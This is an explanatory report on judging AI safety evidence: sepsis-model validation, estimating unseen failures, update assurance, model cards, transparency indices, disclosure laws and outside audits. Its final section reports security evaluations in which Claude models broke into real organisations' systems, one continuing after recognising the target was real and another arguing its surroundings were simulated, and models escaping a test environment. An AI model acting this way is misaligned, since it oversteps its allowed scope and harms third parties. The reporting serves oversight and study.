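Hospitals have also found that a system can perform much worse in use than its developer reported. Hundreds of hospitals used a model sold by Epic Systems, a large American supplier of hospital records software, to predict sepsis, an extreme reaction to infection that can quickly become fatal. The model regularly gave each patient a risk score so that staff could begin treatment early.

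In *External Validation of a Widely Implemented Proprietary Sepsis Prediction Model in Hospitalized Patients* (2021), Wong, Otles and colleagues compared the scores from Epic's sepsis prediction model with what happened in 38,455 stays at the University of Michigan's hospital between December 2018 and October 2019. Patients developed sepsis in 7 percent of the stays. Epic had reported a 76 to 83 percent chance that the model would score a randomly chosen patient with sepsis higher than one without it. The researchers found a 63 percent chance, where 50 percent is no better than guessing.

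At an alert level within Epic's recommended range, the model flagged patients in 18 percent of all stays but missed 67 percent of the sepsis cases. Only 12 percent of the flagged patients had sepsis. The model identified 183 patients with sepsis who had not received antibiotics promptly, but they made up 7 percent of the sepsis cases.

Epic objected that the researchers had not tuned the model to the hospital, which it said users should do before relying on it. The study also covered only one medical centre. But Epic had used billing data to identify sepsis, so its model had learned to predict cases that doctors had already recognised, whereas the researchers applied clinical criteria to the patients' records.

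In October 2022, the health news outlet STAT reported that Epic had overhauled its sepsis model and now advised hospitals to train it on their own patients' data before using it. A later Michigan study, *Evaluation of Sepsis Prediction Models before Onset of Treatment* (Kamran, Tjandra and colleagues, 2024), compared the original model's accuracy at different stages of care. The model ranked patients correctly 87 percent of the time when the researchers counted predictions from the whole hospital stay. This fell to 62 percent for predictions made before patients met the criteria for sepsis, and to 53 percent for predictions made before a doctor had ordered a blood culture. Much of the model's apparent accuracy may therefore have come from signs that doctors already suspected sepsis.

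### Estimating unseen failures

The Michigan researchers could find missed cases because the hospital had records for every patient. The retailer can store every conversation, but no one can read ten million of them a month. Experts could check a random sample, which works well for common failures. For rare failures, the retailer can compare two ways of finding them.

Suppose a filter finds 40 dangerous answers in a month, customers complain about 20, and four appear on both lists. The filter caught a fifth of the answers that customers complained about. If it caught a fifth of all dangerous answers, there were 200 in total, and neither the filter nor the customers caught 144 of them. Biologists use this method, called capture–recapture, to count wild animals. It assumes that being on one list doesn't make an answer more likely to be on the other. In practice, obvious failures will often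 appear on both lists and subtle ones on neither, so the true total is probably higher.

The retailer also has to watch for changes in how people report failures. A newspaper story about the assistant could double the number of complaints even if its answers stayed the same. The federal crash reports had a similar problem in June 2025, when regulators raised the damage threshold for reporting and companies no longer had to report many minor crashes. Anyone comparing the raw counts from before and after could mistake the effect of the new rule for an improvement in safety.

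### When evidence carries over to a new version

Waymo's results combine many software releases. Its fleet had covered 170.7 million driverless miles by the end of 2025, so more than a third of the total comes from the first half of 2026. Waymo says that splitting the results by release would leave less data for each comparison, and that it assesses every new release separately before using it.

How quickly road data can reveal a bad release depends on the type of crash. Suppose a new release has driven five million miles, which would take the whole fleet about nine days. Human drivers would have had about 19 injury crashes over that distance, while at Waymo's average rate there would be three. A release that drove no better than people would therefore stand out. But human drivers would have had only one crash with a serious injury or death, so Waymo could learn almost nothing about the new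 release from the absence of such crashes.

Whether the old miles count for the new version depends on how sure the assessor is that the update did no harm. In their 2020 paper, Zhao and colleagues extend the earlier example to a car that has driven 69 million miles without a death and then receives an update. They calculate how many further miles without a death are needed to support the same claim about the new version:

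| Confidence that the new version is no worse | Further miles without a death |
|---|---|
| 100 percent | None |
| 99 percent | About 19 million |
| 80 percent | About 170 million |

A doubt of just 1 percent adds 19 million miles to the distance required. In the last row, the new version needs more than twice as many miles as the old one did, because the assessor had 90 percent confidence that the old version met a very strict target and has no equally strong separate belief about the new one. If the engineers can justify such a belief for the new version, they should include it in the calculation.

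Reference tests can increase confidence that an update did no harm. For example, the developer could replay on version 3.3 a set of 20,000 real requests that version 3.2 answered safely. If 3.3 also answers them all safely, the developer can have 95 percent confidence, by the same zero-failure bound, that the update causes a new failure in fewer than about 1 in 6,700 such requests. That result is far too weak to support a claim of one failure in 100,000. The test also wouldn't show how 3.3 handles long tasks whose later steps depend on its own earlier actions.

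The developer can then release the new version in stages. If version 3.3 gives a dangerous answer to one request in 10,000, releasing it to everyone would produce about 1,000 dangerous answers in a month, while giving it a random 1 percent of requests would produce about ten. Random assignment also means both versions get the same mix of requests at the same time, so a seasonal change in what customers ask won't look like an effect of the update.

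If the new version handled all 100,000 requests in that first month safely, its failure rate would probably be below 1 in 33,000. Expanding to a million requests the next month could bring up to about 30 failures, and the retailer can decide whether to accept that many. Salako and Muhammad describe earlier work by Bishop and colleagues that uses conservative Bayesian inference in a similar way, where each period of safe operation justifies a limited amount of further use. But staged release protects customers only if the retailer notices failures in time to stop the expansion.

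### Agreeing on changes in advance

An organisation that decides whether to accept an update after seeing its test results may be tempted to lower the pass mark. The American medical-device rules mentioned earlier offer a way to prevent this. A manufacturer normally needs a new review from the Food and Drug Administration (FDA) before making a significant change to a device. Since December 2022, the law has let it submit a "predetermined change control plan" for approval in advance. The FDA's guidance for AI devices, finalised in December 2024, asks for three things:

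- a description of the planned changes, such as retraining on data from new hospitals
- a protocol for making and testing them, including the data, the pass marks and how users will receive the update
- an assessment of the benefits and risks, including how several changes might interact

If the FDA authorises the plan, the manufacturer can release updates without another application, as long as each update follows the plan, makes only changes that the plan covers and meets every pass mark.

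The retailer and developer could write a similar plan into their contract. It might allow monthly retraining on new product information if each version passes tests on the 20,000 replayed requests and a fresh set of safety prompts. Connecting a new tool would require a separate decision. In their template safety arguments for autonomous systems, Bloomfield, Fletcher and colleagues (2021) separate the claim that a change is adequate from the claim that it has been implemented and deployed correctly. The plan should therefore also require a check that customers receive the version that passed.

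Bad updates can still pass under a plan that measures the wrong thing. If a plan for Epic's sepsis model had required only that each update predict billing records as well as the previous one, every version could have passed while continuing to miss most patients with sepsis.

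## What developers publish and what they leave out

Most of the records, test results and logs described so far stay with the developer. Before signing a contract, the retailer can usually read only what the developer chooses to publish or must hand over by law.

### Datasheets, model cards, FactSheets and system cards

Researchers designed each of the older document types for a different object. The datasheet, from Gebru and colleagues, covers a dataset. According to *MetaGAI* (2026), the model card, which Mitchell and colleagues introduced in 2019, summarises a trained model's intended use, test settings, performance and limitations. In the same year, Arnold and colleagues proposed the FactSheet, a supplier's declaration about a whole AI service, which may combine several models.

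Large developers now release much longer documents with their new models, often called "system cards". *What do model reports say about their ChemBio benchmark evaluations?* (2025) uses "system card", "model card" and "model report" interchangeably for a developer's public account of its safety testing. The contents vary a great deal. Mamirov, Azmain and Wang (2025) compared the documents for five leading models of late 2025 in *AI Transparency Atlas*. Anthropic's document for Claude 4.5 included hacking exercises, studies of the model's internal workings and an assessment of its welfare, while xAI's document for Grok 4.1 concentrated on refusals, resistance to attacks and knowledge that could be used for harm.

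| Document | Question it answers | What the retailer still has to find out |
|---|---|---|
| Datasheet | How did somebody build this dataset, and for what purpose? | How a model trained on it behaves |
| Model card | What is this model for, and how did it do in tests? | The exact prompt and scoring rule behind each result |
| FactSheet | What does the supplier declare about this service? | Which facts concern the model and which concern the software around it |
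| System card | What safety tests did the developer run, and with what results? | How often the assistant will fail with the retailer's own customers |

In *EvalCards*, Dhar, Sánchez Villegas and colleagues (2025) reviewed 68 papers on evaluation reporting and concluded that the older formats don't fully meet the needs of people who want to judge a general-purpose model's test results. The model card template has room for results but doesn't require the writer to link each claimed ability to a benchmark, a prompt and a scoring rule. A FactSheet can mix facts about the model with facts about the service. This matters less to the retailer, which will use the whole service, but it still needs to know whether a clean result is due to the model or to the filter in front of it.

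### What a reader needs to judge a score

A reader of a published score needs the same items as the test record described earlier, from the exact version to the excluded prompts. The newer reporting formats add several more:

- the property under test, and the reasons for thinking that the test measures it
- the benchmark, the part of it that the testers used, and the scoring rule
- the types of input that the testers tried, such as text or images, which may be fewer than the model supports
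- the way they prompted the model, for example with worked examples
- any overlap between the test questions and the training data
- who ran the test, and their relationship to the developer
- known limitations, and any outside assessment of the same version
- a way to challenge the result, and a team responsible for answering

Dhar and colleagues tried to complete such a card from the published evaluation reports of three models. For Qwen3-4B-Base, a small model from Alibaba, they found scores on 11 benchmarks but no scoring rule for six of them, and no safety results or outside risk assessments. For OLMo-2-1124-7B-Instruct, they found a scoring rule for all nine ability scores. But the only safety result was 80.6 on a suite called Tülu 3 Safety, with no metric, so a reader can't tell whether 80.6 is the share of harmful requests that the model refused, an average over several tests or something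 else. The model's score of 85.1 on school maths problems came from prompts that contained eight worked examples, which ordinary users would rarely supply.

*STREAM (ChemBio)* (2025), by McCaslin and colleagues, is a standard for a much narrower area. It sets 28 criteria in six categories for reporting tests of dangerous chemical and biological capabilities, and includes examples of excellent reporting. Developers can use it as a checklist, and outsiders can use it to assess existing reports, which often contain too little information for anyone else to vouch for the quality of the tests. *What do model reports say about their ChemBio benchmark evaluations?* applied the criteria to three reports from spring 2025. All three came out before the standard, so the comparison measures ordinary practice at the time, not compliance.

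Developers seem especially likely to leave out information about the judge. *Fairness Failure in Generative Models is an Evaluation Problem* (2026) rates model cards and FactSheets as "limited" in what they disclose about who or what scored the answers, and benchmark standards as "minimal". The paper proposes a competing format, so its ratings may be harsh. Still, the omission would be serious for the retailer. If the developer's card had named judge 4, the retailer could have acted as soon as it heard that this judge passes every answer in Polish.

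### An audit of 100,000 published results

Developers have been slow to adopt new forms, partly because filling them in repeats work they have already done for a model card. In *Evaluation Cards*, Reuel, Chim and colleagues (2026) therefore describe software they built to collect results from existing sources and show what is missing from each. (This project is separate from the similarly named EvalCards.) They chose the fields after reviewing 52 papers and refined the tool through interviews with 12 evaluators, engineers and policy staff.

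The software traces each score to the specific measurement behind it. For example, it traces a claim that GPT-5 scored 0.994 "on MATH" to a figure from the testing firm Artificial Analysis for accuracy on the advanced part of the MATH-500 benchmark. Without assigning grades, the software then checks whether a reader has the settings needed to repeat the test, how much documentation exists, who reported the score, and whether scores from different sources are comparable.

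By June 2026 the collection held about 102,000 results for 5,816 models on 635 benchmarks. For an ordinary test, the software checks for only two settings, the temperature and the maximum length of an answer. Yet 96.5 percent of the combinations of model, benchmark and metric lacked at least one required setting. Maximum length matters because if a test cuts answers off after 50 words, the judge may never see the dangerous part of an answer about cleaning products.

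Developers reported fewer of the basic settings than outsiders did. In 180 cases where both had reported on the same model and benchmark, the developers' entries contained none of these settings, while the outsiders' entries contained 16.6 percent of them on average. None of the benchmark records linked to a test plan registered in advance, the safeguard suggested earlier against missing results.

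For 98.2 percent of model-benchmark pairs, only one party had reported a score, so there was nothing to compare it with. Of the 181 cases where several organisations had reported on the same metric, 94 showed a difference of more than 5 percent. Among all pairs with more than one source, only 7.2 percent showed a difference that large, probably because many of those sources had no metric in common. The 5 percent threshold also does not account for chance. On a benchmark of 100 questions, a model can gain or lose five correct answers just by being run again.

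The software takes many of its results from leaderboards and shared test logs, so some of the missing settings may be published elsewhere, such as a temperature stated in the appendix of a developer's technical report. Reuel and colleagues argue that the gaps are in the public record and would appear on any platform that used the same sources. That fairly describes what a reader finds beside a score, but the retailer should still check the developer's own report before concluding that the developer never disclosed a setting.

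### The Foundation Model Transparency Index

The Foundation Model Transparency Index covers a wider range of disclosures, from training data to effects on society. Researchers at Stanford and other universities use it to score companies on what they reveal about their main models. The third edition, *The 2025 Foundation Model Transparency Index* (Wan, Klyman and colleagues, 2025), scored 13 companies on 100 indicators. Seven companies reported on their own practices. The researchers gathered the information on the other six, using an AI agent to help with the search, and reviewed everything the agent found.

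The average score was 40.69 out of 100. IBM scored 95, the highest in the Index's history, while xAI and Midjourney each scored 14. The companies fell into three distinct groups, with three companies averaging 78, seven averaging 36 and three averaging 15. The top three sell mainly to other businesses, and they may score higher because business customers ask more questions.

Two of the findings bear directly on test results. Companies often published scores without enough detail for outsiders to repeat the tests, and none adequately disclosed how far its training data overlapped with its test questions. A customer therefore can't rule out that test questions leaked into the training data, which would make a clean result on 3,000 prompts nearly worthless.

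The average fell 17 points from 58 in 2024, but the two years' averages are not directly comparable. Stanford CRFM's *The Foundation Model Transparency Index* (2025) explains that the researchers had added indicators on new topics and made several old ones stricter. A company could therefore publish the same information in both years and still lose points. Stanford HAI's *Transparency in AI is on the Decline* (2025) presented the drop as a decline in transparency.

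The set of companies also changed between 2024 and 2025. Five of the 14 companies from 2024 were absent in 2025, while Alibaba, DeepSeek, Midjourney and xAI were new. The four new companies averaged 21.5 points and the other nine averaged about 49, so adding the newcomers lowered the 2025 average by more than eight points.

Part of the decline reflects reduced disclosure, though. AI21 Labs disclosed its training compute, energy use and carbon emissions in 2024 but not in 2025. Meta released no technical report for its Llama 4 model, and the company's score fell from 60 to 31. Seven of the nine companies in both editions scored lower. The tougher indicators might explain the small drops for Amazon (2 points), Anthropic (5) and Google (6), but Mistral's fall from 55 to 18 is much harder to explain that way.

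The share of contacted companies that agreed to prepare a report also fell from 74 percent in 2024 to 30 percent in 2025. The 2024 reports led companies to publish new information on an average of 16.6 indicators each. When a company stops preparing reports, the public loses information, and the company's score may fall even if its existing documents stay the same.

Publishing a model's weights doesn't guarantee a high score. Among developers that release weights, IBM and AI21 Labs averaged 81, while DeepSeek, Meta and Alibaba averaged 30. The retailer could download a model from any of them, run its own tests and compute its own hashes, but it would still have to rely on the developer to learn what went into the training.

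### Counting what model documents contain

Mamirov and colleagues examined 100 model cards from Hugging Face alongside the documents for the five leading models, and found 947 different section names. Information about how to use a model appeared under 97 names, evaluation under 52 and even licences under eight. These counts measure inconsistent naming more than missing information, because two cards can contain the same facts under different headings. But the inconsistency means a retailer comparing ten models can't simply look up the same section in each.

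More than 90 of the 100 cards covered the model's architecture and its evaluation metrics, but only about 65 mentioned safety evaluation, often superficially.

The researchers then scored 50 models automatically. For each topic, a program searched public sources, and three language models voted on whether the information was detailed, merely mentioned or absent. This cost less than $3 in total. Information about tests for deceptive behaviour was worth up to 4 points per model, and the 50 models together lost 148 of the possible 200 points. Some of that loss may be unfair, because the sample included vision models, and testing them for deception may make little sense.

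xAI scored about 80 percent in this survey but 14 out of 100 in the Transparency Index. The two use different criteria. Mamirov and colleagues gave 45 percent of the weight to safety evaluation and critical risks, while the Index includes many more questions about data, computing resources and use after release. The Index team had also settled its scores by October 2025, before xAI released Grok 4.1. Both scores may therefore be defensible, but a retailer that saw only one would get a very different impression of xAI depending on which it saw.

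Newer surveys have found similar unevenness. *ES-Trace* (October 2026) scored the cards of 26 code-writing models on 20 aspects of ethical sourcing. The mean score was 1.77 out of 5, and 55 percent of the scores were zero. The cards largely neglected six aspects, mostly concerning labour and social effects.

*Current Model Cards Are Insufficient for Downstream Governance of Open-Weight Foundation Models* (August 2026) found that a model's popularity explained less than 1 percent of the variation in how deeply its card covered governance. It also found that the use of safety terms depended mainly on which company wrote the card. Counting terms is a crude measure, since a card can mention safety repeatedly without reporting any test.

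The same paper points out that many models are trained partly on the output of other models, and that developers rarely disclose this in a standard way. If the base model behind version 3.0 of the assistant had been trained on the output of another company's model, the retailer might have no way to know. The assistant could then inherit a fault from that other model that the developer's published documents don't mention.

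### Legal duties in December 2026

The EU's AI Act requires developers of general-purpose models, which can perform a wide range of tasks, to document them. These duties apply from 2 August 2025, with special rules for models on the market by then, according to the European Commission's *General Purpose AI Models in the AI Act* (2024). Amendments that took effect in July 2026 did not suspend these duties (Steptoe, *EU AI Act Amendments Enter Into Force*).

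Under the consolidated text in the European Commission's *Article 53*, the public gets a summary of a model's training content, and companies that intend to build the model into their own systems get information about its capabilities and limitations. The AI Office (the Commission's supervisory body for AI) and national authorities can request the full technical documentation, including test results.

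If the retailer builds its assistant on another company's model, it would probably be entitled to the information for companies. The European Commission's *Annex XII* lists the minimum contents, including the model's intended tasks, its size and architecture, instructions for integrating it, and the type and origin of its training and testing data. Test results are not on the list. But Article 53 requires enough information for "a good understanding of the capabilities and limitations" of the model, so the retailer could argue that nobody can understand the limitations without seeing the results. The developer could reply that a written description is enough, and that the article also protects its trade secrets.

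A retailer that chooses a free and open-source model may be entitled to even less. Developers of such models don't have to give this documentation to companies or regulators unless the model poses a "systemic risk", a term the Act reserves for high-impact models whose effects could spread widely through the EU. Either way, the developers have to publish the training summary.

Regulators can see much more. *Annex XI*, as published on artificialintelligenceact.eu, requires the file to describe the training methods, main design choices, computing resources and energy use. For models with systemic risk, the file must also cover the evaluation criteria, metrics and results and, where relevant, adversarial testing measures. But developers only have to hand it over on request, so a file can be complete and up to date without any official ever reading it.

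The Act has stricter rules for "high-risk" systems, such as some that identify people from biometric data, but these rules don't apply yet. The European Commission's *Article 11* requires providers to prepare technical documentation before putting such a system on the market, so that authorities and certification bodies can check that it complies. The Commission's *Annex IV* requires this documentation to identify the system's version and its relation to earlier versions. The Commission's *Article 12* requires systems to be able to log events automatically, and artificialintelligenceact.eu's *Article 19* requires providers to keep the logs for at least six months.

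The European Union's *Regulation (EU) 2026/1744* (2026) postponed all of this, citing delays in the technical standards that companies need in order to comply. The rules will apply from 2 December 2027 to sensitive uses listed in the Act and from 2 August 2028 to AI in products that EU safety law already covers. With some exceptions, such as systems for public authorities, a system on the market before the relevant date is exempt until its design changes significantly. An assistant that handles shop refunds would probably not count as high-risk.

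California's law on frontier AI models, SB 53, took effect on 1 January 2026 (Davis Wright Tremaine, *California Enacts AI Frontier Model Disclosure Law*, 2025). According to a bill analysis from the California Legislature, large developers of the most powerful models must publish a safety framework and transparency reports, and report critical safety incidents to the state's Office of Emergency Services. They must also update the framework every year and report their assessments of catastrophic risk to the state, according to the law firm ZwillGen (2025).

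New York's RAISE Act will impose similar duties from 1 January 2027. The state amended the act in March 2026 to align it with California's law and gave the Department of Financial Services power to make and enforce rules, according to Davis Wright Tremaine's *NY Overhauls Transparency and Governance Requirements for Frontier AI Developers* (2026). Morrison Foerster's *New York Amends the RAISE Act to Align More Closely with California* puts the maximum penalty at $1 million per violation.

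| Information | Who receives it | Status in December 2026 |
|---|---|---|
| EU: summary of training content | The public | Applies since 2 August 2025 |
| EU: capabilities and limitations of a general-purpose model | Companies that build on it | Applies since 2 August 2025 |
| EU: full model documentation with test results | AI Office and national authorities, on request | Applies since 2 August 2025 |
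| EU: documentation of high-risk systems | Authorities and certification bodies | Applies from 2 December 2027 or 2 August 2028 |
| EU: logs of high-risk systems | The provider keeps them | Applies from 2 December 2027 or 2 August 2028 |
| California: safety framework and transparency reports | The public | Applies since 1 January 2026 |
| California: critical incidents and catastrophic-risk assessments | The state | Applies since 1 January 2026 |
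| New York: risk management documents, disclosures and incident reports | The public and the state | Applies from 1 January 2027 |

The American laws mainly cover catastrophic risks, so a developer could probably comply with both without publishing anything about wrong refunds or product advice. To get test results on these, the retailer has to ask for them in its contract.

### Reasons for withholding information

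Mamirov and colleagues give several reasons why documentation is patchy. Producing it takes staff time, the people who have the information work in separate teams, and developers face several competing formats. Publishing details of training methods and data can also help competitors.

Trade secrecy is a reasonable ground for withholding a training recipe, but it can't explain most of the gaps in the audit of published results, because a competitor gains almost nothing from learning that somebody tested a model at a temperature of 0.7. IBM's score of 95 also suggests that a company can disclose far more than most do and stay in business. IBM is the only company in the Index that gives outside parties such as auditors access to its training data. But developers of the most capable models may have more to lose, so IBM's example doesn't show how much they could safely reveal.

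Privacy is a stronger reason to withhold information, particularly logs and real conversations. Under Article 12, the logs of certain biometric systems must contain the input that led to a match and identify the people who checked the result. Publishing those logs would expose the person matched and the staff. The retailer's conversations contain customers' names, addresses and complaints. The retailer could instead publish how many conversations its experts checked, how they chose them and how many failures they found.

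Publishing every question and answer from a test on biological weapons might also help somebody make one. Publishing even harmless prompts can spoil a test through the leaks described earlier. In both cases, the developer can instead publish the number of questions, their topics, the scoring rule and a few safe examples. It can also publish a hash of the full set, which would let a reviewer confirm later that nobody had replaced the questions.

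Tiered access is the usual remedy for material that is too sensitive to publish. Article 53 works this way, and *What do model reports say about their ChemBio benchmark evaluations?* notes that some developers already share more detail with national AI safety institutes than with the public. The paper also argues that wider publication would let more experts suggest improvements to the tests. Under tiered access, the retailer depends on what somebody else decides to examine, and an institute that tests whether a model helps with weapons won't check how it handles refunds. A large retailer might negotiate its own access by signing a confidentiality agreement and reading the test records at the developer's office, but a small shop probably couldn't.

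Rules on redaction can at least make omissions visible. Stanford Law School's *AI Life Cycle Core Principles Framework Scoring Analysis* (2025) lists a section on redaction in an August 2025 version of SB 53. If a developer must mark what it removed and explain why, a reader can tell a withheld result from a test that nobody ran.

### Why a complete document can still be wrong

Disclosure scores measure how much a company has stated, and the scorers generally don't test whether the statements are true. In the survey by Mamirov and colleagues, three language models checked for specific and substantive information, so a precise false statement could receive full marks. Reuel and colleagues acknowledge that their completeness score doesn't measure how rigorous a test is, and that they rely on evaluators' own statements about their ties to the developer.

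A high score doesn't mean that a company's practices are good, either. In the 2024 Transparency Index, several companies disclosed new information by clarifying that they did not use human labour to create training data. That was useful to know, but it didn't make their models safer. Wan and colleagues also found that companies that prepared their own reports scored considerably higher, and concluded that effort has a large influence on the scores. A company could therefore improve its score by assigning more staff to the report, without running any new tests.

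Accurate statements can also mislead. A complete and correct card for version 3.2 would have received the highest score for completeness despite judge 4's flaw.

Detail still has some value as evidence, because other people can check it. A claim that the assistant has undergone "rigorous testing" is too vague to refute. If the developer states that a particular version had no failures on a particular set of 3,000 prompts, anyone with access to both can repeat the test, so a false statement is riskier to make.

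The law adds to that risk in some cases. Under the 2026 amendments to the EU's AI Act, operators of AI systems under the AI Office's direct supervision face fines if they answer its requests with incorrect, incomplete or misleading information. The August 2025 version of SB 53 had a section prohibiting false statements. But such penalties will deter a developer only if it expects somebody to check, and in the law itself, *California SB 53* (2025), the California Legislature acknowledges that safety will also depend on developers "taking due care".

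## What outside reviewers and incident investigations found

Few retailers could check a developer's statements themselves, even with the developer's permission. An outside reviewer can check them on the retailers' behalf if the developer grants enough access and lets the reviewer publish the findings.

### What an outsider can add

A reviewer with no stake in the assistant's success has less reason to overlook a bad result. A reviewer with access to unpublished records can also look for what the developer left out. If the developer ran five sets of 3,000 prompts and reported only the best, the reviewer could probably find the other four in its computing logs. The reviewer can also repeat a test or devise a new one. Someone who reads Polish could give judge 4 a plainly dangerous answer in that language and find the flaw within minutes.

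Brundage, Dreksler and colleagues (2026), in *Frontier AI Auditing*, want such reviews to become routine for the most capable systems. They write that most outside assessments today rely on public information, which rarely shows the exact conditions of a test or whether somebody softened a bad finding. Developers that do open their records usually negotiate a separate contract for each review and can influence its timing, scope and publication.

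Brundage and colleagues propose four levels of assurance. At the lower levels auditors depend heavily on what the company tells them, and at the highest they could rule out any serious deception. Brundage and colleagues place the best current practice at the first level and consider the top two not yet feasible. They also want auditors to disclose financial ties and to wait before moving between auditing and industry jobs. Each finding would list its assumptions and lapse when one of them fails. Some contributors work for organisations that carry out such reviews, so they have a stake in the proposal, but its requirements would apply to their own employers too.

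Readers also need to know who conducted a review and how. Staufer, Yang and colleagues proposed in 2025 that auditors attach an "audit card" to their results. The card would state who did the audit, its scope and methods, the auditors' access, the safeguards for the integrity of the process, and any review of the auditors' work.

Two reviews from 2026 supply many of these facts. The longer one is *Independent Assessment of AI R&D Acceleration at Anthropic in October 2026* (2026) by METR, a nonprofit in Berkeley that evaluates AI models. Bot Mutiny's *METR Estimates Anthropic Is Improving Its Models About Twice as Fast* (2026) summarises the assessment's terms. The other review, *Brief independent investigation of agents' behavior, reasoning and collaboration* (Wijk, Cotra and Greenblatt, 2026), studied an incident at OpenAI. Wijk and Cotra work for METR, and Greenblatt is chief scientist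 of Redwood Research.

| | Review at Anthropic | Review at OpenAI |
|---|---|---|
| Staff and time | About two and a half full-time posts for 11 weeks | Three people, six days on site in total |
| Material | Internal data and about 15 interviews | More than 1,000 unredacted transcripts, and answers from staff |
| Left out | How Anthropic divides computing power between capabilities and safety | OpenAI's own investigation and planned remedies |
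| Payment | None, but free use of Anthropic's models | None |
| Control over publication | Anthropic could redact unpublished information | OpenAI could redact unpublished information |
| Effect of redactions | Most of the most informative evidence is missing | Nothing important is missing, except where the text marks it |

The first check listed under "Left out" was in the original plan, but Anthropic dropped it midway, before METR had reached any conclusion on it. METR disclosed that one team member had received and declined a job offer from Anthropic, and that a colleague without this conflict reviewed that person's work.

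Outside reviewers who refuse payment from AI companies avoid one source of pressure, but they still need the companies to give them access. METR has worked with OpenAI, Anthropic, Google DeepMind, Meta and Amazon, and acknowledges that criticising a company's redactions could affect its future access.

### METR's estimate of Anthropic's progress

Anthropic uses its models in the research that produces their successors. If this speeds up progress enough, safety work may not keep pace, so the company covers the subject in its risk reports. METR asked whether progress at Anthropic had accelerated and how much of any acceleration was due to AI.

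The data included scores for unreleased models, measures of several stages of training, the computing power used for each, and forecasts for a future model, according to METR's list, quoted in *AI R&D Is Accelerating Towards Potential RSI in 2027* (Mowshowitz, 2026). METR worked from records and interviews and did not ask to try the unreleased models.

The main published calculation uses an index that combines many benchmarks. METR compared how fast Anthropic's models' scores on it rose before and after October 2025, and found that the later rate was 1.9 times the earlier one. The 95 percent confidence interval is 1.5 to 2.8, but it covers only the uncertainty in each model's score. Under other reasonable assumptions the estimate ranged from 1.1 to 2.9, and with every developer's models included it was 1.4.

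Most of the team concluded that Anthropic was improving its models about twice as fast as before on well-specified tasks, though a figure near 1.3 times or 3 times would not have surprised them. They confidently ruled out faster growth in training compute as the cause. They guessed that AI accounted for about 80 percent of the acceleration.

Unpublished records of Anthropic's unreleased models, each dated by when most employees could first use it, made it less plausible that the company had made a single jump and then continued at its old pace. Someone who looked only at released models could still argue that it had. Mowshowitz notes that adding the newest internal models raised the estimate from about 1.7 to 1.9.

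Some of the internal evidence was poor. In informal polls, employees said on average that the best internal model made them 12 times faster at their own work. *Twice as Fast, Mostly Redacted* (Brinsa, 2026) reports that METR gave these answers very little weight. A researcher's own speed is weak evidence of the company's speed, because an experiment that now takes an afternoon to set up may still have to wait for a training run.

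### The August risk report

In its public August report, Anthropic acknowledged that AI had sped up its research considerably, "but not yet by a factor of 2". METR also read the private version, which gave a central estimate just below two. Anthropic thought this estimate was more likely too high than too low, but that a factor above two was plausible. Using figures from the private version, METR calculated that one leading indicator implied a speedup factor of 1.97, and suggested that "roughly two" would have been more informative.

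METR therefore judged that the public report "overall understates the level of acceleration" (Chan and Huamani, 2026, *Anthropic is rapidly accelerating AI development amid slowdown calls*, Associated Press). The published sentence may have been literally true, since 1.97 is less than 2. But most readers would take "not yet" to mean that the company was not close, and only someone with the private version could see how close it was.

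In METR's *Review of the "Risks from automated R&D" section in Anthropic's Risk Report* (2026), the reviewers agreed that catastrophic risks from the models of 15 July were low, though they found that Anthropic had described the evidence badly. They also thought those models had plausibly already crossed the early warning threshold.

METR had been harsher about Anthropic's previous report. In May, METR (2026) found that the February report did not adequately support its conclusion, partly because it relied on a staff survey with too few people and overly coarse questions.

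### What readers can't check

Anthropic redacted most of the evidence that METR found most informative, saying it wanted to withhold "confidential information that could accelerate other AI developers". Sam McCandlish, a co-founder of Anthropic, acknowledged that the redactions made METR's work harder to check, but defended them by saying the details were commercially sensitive and could help other laboratories go faster.

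The reason for the removals is plausible, because the missing items include estimates of algorithmic progress, and a competitor might learn from those which lines of research work. But Anthropic alone decided what to remove, while it was preparing to sell shares to the public, and an outsider can't tell whether a number was removed because it was a trade secret or because it was embarrassing. Anthropic did let METR publish the finding that the August report understated the acceleration, which is evidence against the worst suspicions about the removals.

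The redactions matter more for some conclusions than for others. The published calculations alone suggest that progress sped up by a factor of between 1.1 and 2.9. METR's own range of about 1.3 to 3 is hardly narrower, so the redacted evidence adds little precision. METR also found no bottleneck, such as a shortage of data or computing power, holding back progress. But Anthropic redacted details about bottlenecks and forecasts, so the public has to rely mostly on METR's judgment about what happens next.

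METR had the right to say that material had been redacted and whether its findings depended on it. It also published a table of the kinds of evidence it could not discuss, so readers can at least see where the gaps are. In the 2025 pilot of these reviews, METR (2025) had found Anthropic's redactions to its own risk report justified on balance. Brundage and colleagues propose that auditors give the full report to the company's board and, in some cases, to regulators. Unlike a customer, a regulator could then check whether the hidden evidence supports the published conclusion.

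### Four tests that reached real systems

On 21 July 2026, OpenAI disclosed that its models had escaped from a test environment and broken into another company's systems. Anthropic then searched the records of 141,006 runs of its own security tests. Its *Investigating three real-world incidents in our cybersecurity evaluations* (2026), published on 30 July, reported three cases in which Claude models had entered the systems of real organisations. Anthropic disclosed a fourth in September.

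| Model | Runs | What happened outside the test | How the model responded |
|---|---|---|---|
| Claude Opus 4.7 | 4 | Took data from a real company and deleted records | Recognised that the company was real and continued |
| Claude Mythos 5 | 1 | Published a harmful software package, which ran on 15 real systems | Argued that its surroundings were simulated and continued |
| Internal research model | 1 | Broke into a company's application | Eventually concluded that the target was real and stopped |
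| Early version of Claude Opus 4.6 | 1 | Broke into outside organisations' systems | Attacked after it was unable to abort the task |

The instructions for these tests wrongly described a simulation without internet access. Anthropic and Irregular, the partner company that built the tests, had misunderstood each other, and neither knew that the machines were connected to the internet.

The record of the test conditions was therefore wrong, although the people who made it believed it was correct. Hashes and signatures would not have exposed the error. The test record for the retailer's assistant has a similar entry, "refund tool disconnected". To confirm that entry, the developer has to attempt a refund just before the test and see it fail.

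Anthropic adopted the same principle for its own tests in *Improving our alignment and security efforts* (31 August 2026). It asks partners to verify before every evaluation that the environment is sealed. They also have to confirm that each task has a solution, since models look for other routes when it doesn't, and to monitor runs as they happen. Instructions should now tell the model not to use the internet, instead of telling it that it has no access, because a ban still applies if somebody misconfigures a machine and the model can get online.

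### What the logs showed, and what searches missed

Investigators could reconstruct the incidents because the transcripts contained each model's actions and its written reasoning. Anthropic began its search on 23 July and had found the first three cases by the next day. Some of those transcripts dated from April. Before the search, Anthropic had generally reviewed only a sample of transcripts after an evaluation. The two affected organisations that it could reach at first had noticed nothing.

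The search also missed a set of transcripts that contained the fourth incident, from January. Anthropic found them in August while gathering material for METR's outside review, which had not yet started.

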